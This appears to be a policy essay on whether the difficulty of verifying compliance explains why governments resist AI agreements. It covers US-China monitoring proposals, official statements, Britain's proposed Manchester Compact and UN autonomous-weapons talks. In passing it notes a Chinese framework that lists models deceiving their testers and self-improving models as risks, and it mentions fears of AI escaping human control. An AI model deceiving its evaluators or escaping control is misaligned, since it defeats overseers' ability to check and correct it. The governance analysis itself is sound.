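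Mark Daley argues in War on the Rocks in August 2026 that better monitoring can increase mistrust. He imagines that the United States and China agree to declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it. Neither would have to stop developing AI, but each would get some warning of what the other was doing. To check a declaration, inspectors might ask about chips, connections and network traffic. The answers could also show them how quickly the country could expand its computing and which sites did military work.

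Coe and Vaynman made a similar argument about older weapons, but Daley adds that AI makes the problem worse because it can extract secrets from data that seems harmless. A monthly statement that a site has stayed under the limit reveals very little, but an hourly record of power use contains 8,760 readings a year, which a rival could use to work out when a company runs its largest experiments or how often its equipment fails. Governments also have to consider what future AI systems might learn from data that inspectors stored years earlier.

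Daley proposes separating the evidence of compliance from everything else, in a way that the inspected country can check for itself. Daley admits it is a conjecture that engineers can do this against another government. The argument is more convincing about detailed monitoring than about better monitoring in general, because a device that gave the same answer from less data would reduce mistrust, and better satellite pictures need no inspectors.

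Daley also accepts that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint. A government that expects a lead in AI to give it lasting dominance has little reason to warn its rivals. In Daley's account, the 1963 dispute over whether to allow three or seven nuclear inspections was a political argument about how much uncertainty to accept, so better seismographs could not have settled it.

Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), twelve authors from the United States, China and elsewhere, take a more cautious approach in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. They suggest turning broad goals into specific claims that someone can check, and group methods of checking by whether they rely on oversight, technical proof or infrastructure. They also want research on tools that both countries would trust. If both had helped to design a chip or sensor, each would have less reason to suspect that it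 contained a trap. They present this work as preparation for a time when more capable AI may require more ambitious agreements.

American proposals can be harder for China to trust when they combine verification with the pursuit of advantage. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues present the Institute for Progress's plans for verification technology alongside a call for the United States to extend its lead over China, partly to gain leverage in negotiations. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether the monitoring would help extend that lead, even though an American official might see no conflict between the two aims.

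### What reasons do governments give?

Sacks's statement is the clearest case of an American official giving weak verification as a reason to reject an AI agreement. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) identifies him as co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers. But he made the statement in a television interview, not as a negotiating position. He also said that China had "already rejected" a slowdown, and if that was true, even perfect monitoring would not have led to an agreement.

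Trump gave different reasons, telling reporters that the warnings about AI were exaggerated and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Ynet's *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* quotes a post in which he called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". If he believes this, he would have little reason to sign an agreement even if compliance were easy to check.

House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium because he thought China would overtake the United States. His objection may partly be about verification, since it would be much weaker if China had to stop too and Americans could confirm that it had. Baker and colleagues argue that lawmakers in both countries have backed away from stricter AI rules for fear of falling behind. Better verification might therefore change Johnson's position more than Trump's.

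If a government wanted an agreement and lacked only the tools to check compliance, it could pay to develop them, as the United States did with seismology. But in August 2026, the Institute for Progress was still urging the US government to do this for AI.

The Trump administration has been willing to talk to China about AI. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that on 20 September the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. He called more transparency between them "very important", according to The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?* Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that after Xi's visit, the White House announced a regular dialogue and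 a communication channel for AI incidents.

Such a channel needs no inspectors, but it depends on governments choosing to report their own accidents. The two countries may have settled for it because they couldn't check compliance with anything more ambitious. The channel would also suit two governments that didn't want to limit AI. Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. On 2 October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had also announced a voluntary accord signed by the leaders of six American technology companies.

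Chinese officials responded to the September calls for a slowdown mainly by accusing Americans of trying to contain China. The foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации* reports that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, accused some countries of using national security as an excuse to restrict others' access to advanced technology. Xi said in Washington that AI must always remain under human control, which is compatible with an agreement but doesn't commit China to one.

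A social media account linked to Chinese state media came closer to raising verification. It said that substantive talks could start only after the United States had shown that safety rules worked on its own companies. This is a demand for proof of American restraint, but the account's posts are not official government statements.

Outside experts offer other explanations. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, argues that Chinese policymakers think AI is still a long way from being able to escape human control, partly because Chinese companies have less computing power. They worry more about deepfakes, political unrest and cyberattacks. If Chan is right, China would have little interest in a slowdown even if both sides could check compliance perfectly. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists verification among the concerns that could undermine the talks,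 along with intent, access, security and relative advantage.

China's domestic rules provide some evidence that verification isn't the main obstacle to international AI agreements. Chinese regulators can already inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services. A national framework also lists self-improving models and models that deceive their testers as risks, according to *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* in The Indian Express. But the framework is only guidance, and Chinese rules don't give independent evaluators continuing access to a company while it trains a model. China could require this access at home without trusting the United States. It may not have done so because it doesn't want to slow its own companies.

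### Britain's Manchester Compact

The British government has called for an agreement without first settling how to check it. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that countries must agree that humans will always keep control of AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* explains that Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. The compact would ask that:

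- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Burnham justified acting by the danger itself. In the parliamentary transcript *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he quotes an AI Security Institute letter saying that companies now use AI to build their next models, which seems to be speeding up development. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that he wants leaders to sign the compact at a summit in November 2027. He also said that waiting until then to act would be too slow, according to *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

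This counts against the idea that governments propose only what they can already verify. But the compact, as Burnham has described it, is easier to check than a limit on training, because independent experts would examine companies, probably with their cooperation, rather than search another country for hidden data centres. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, which may show how much the checks would involve.

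Britain's existing tools may have influenced the proposed compact, which offers other countries the institute's help with evaluating models. The institute has about eight times the annual budget of its American counterpart, and a government with many skilled testers could easily come to see testing as part of the solution. But Britain set up the institute in 2023 because it was already worried about advanced AI, so that concern may explain both the institute and the compact.

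### Rules for weapons that choose their own targets

Nine days before Burnham's speech, governments at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) reports that the decision followed 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to write a text.

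Compliance would be very hard to check. A drone that needs a pilot's approval to fire could look identical to one that doesn't, because the difference may be only in the software. An army could show inspectors one version and install another after they left. To catch this, inspectors might need to read the software or the records of real attacks, which few armies would allow.

Governments agreed to negotiate even though compliance is hard to check, so the difficulty evidently doesn't stop them from wanting some kind of rule. It may affect how firm the rule is, since they left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. But both countries could have taken these positions simply because they want to keep using the weapons.

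The text due in two years should provide better evidence. If governments accept a binding ban without inspections, they will repeat what they did with biological weapons in 1972. If they choose voluntary rules, the records of the talks may help show why. A government's objection about verification would be more believable if that government had also proposed a way to check compliance or offered to pay for one.
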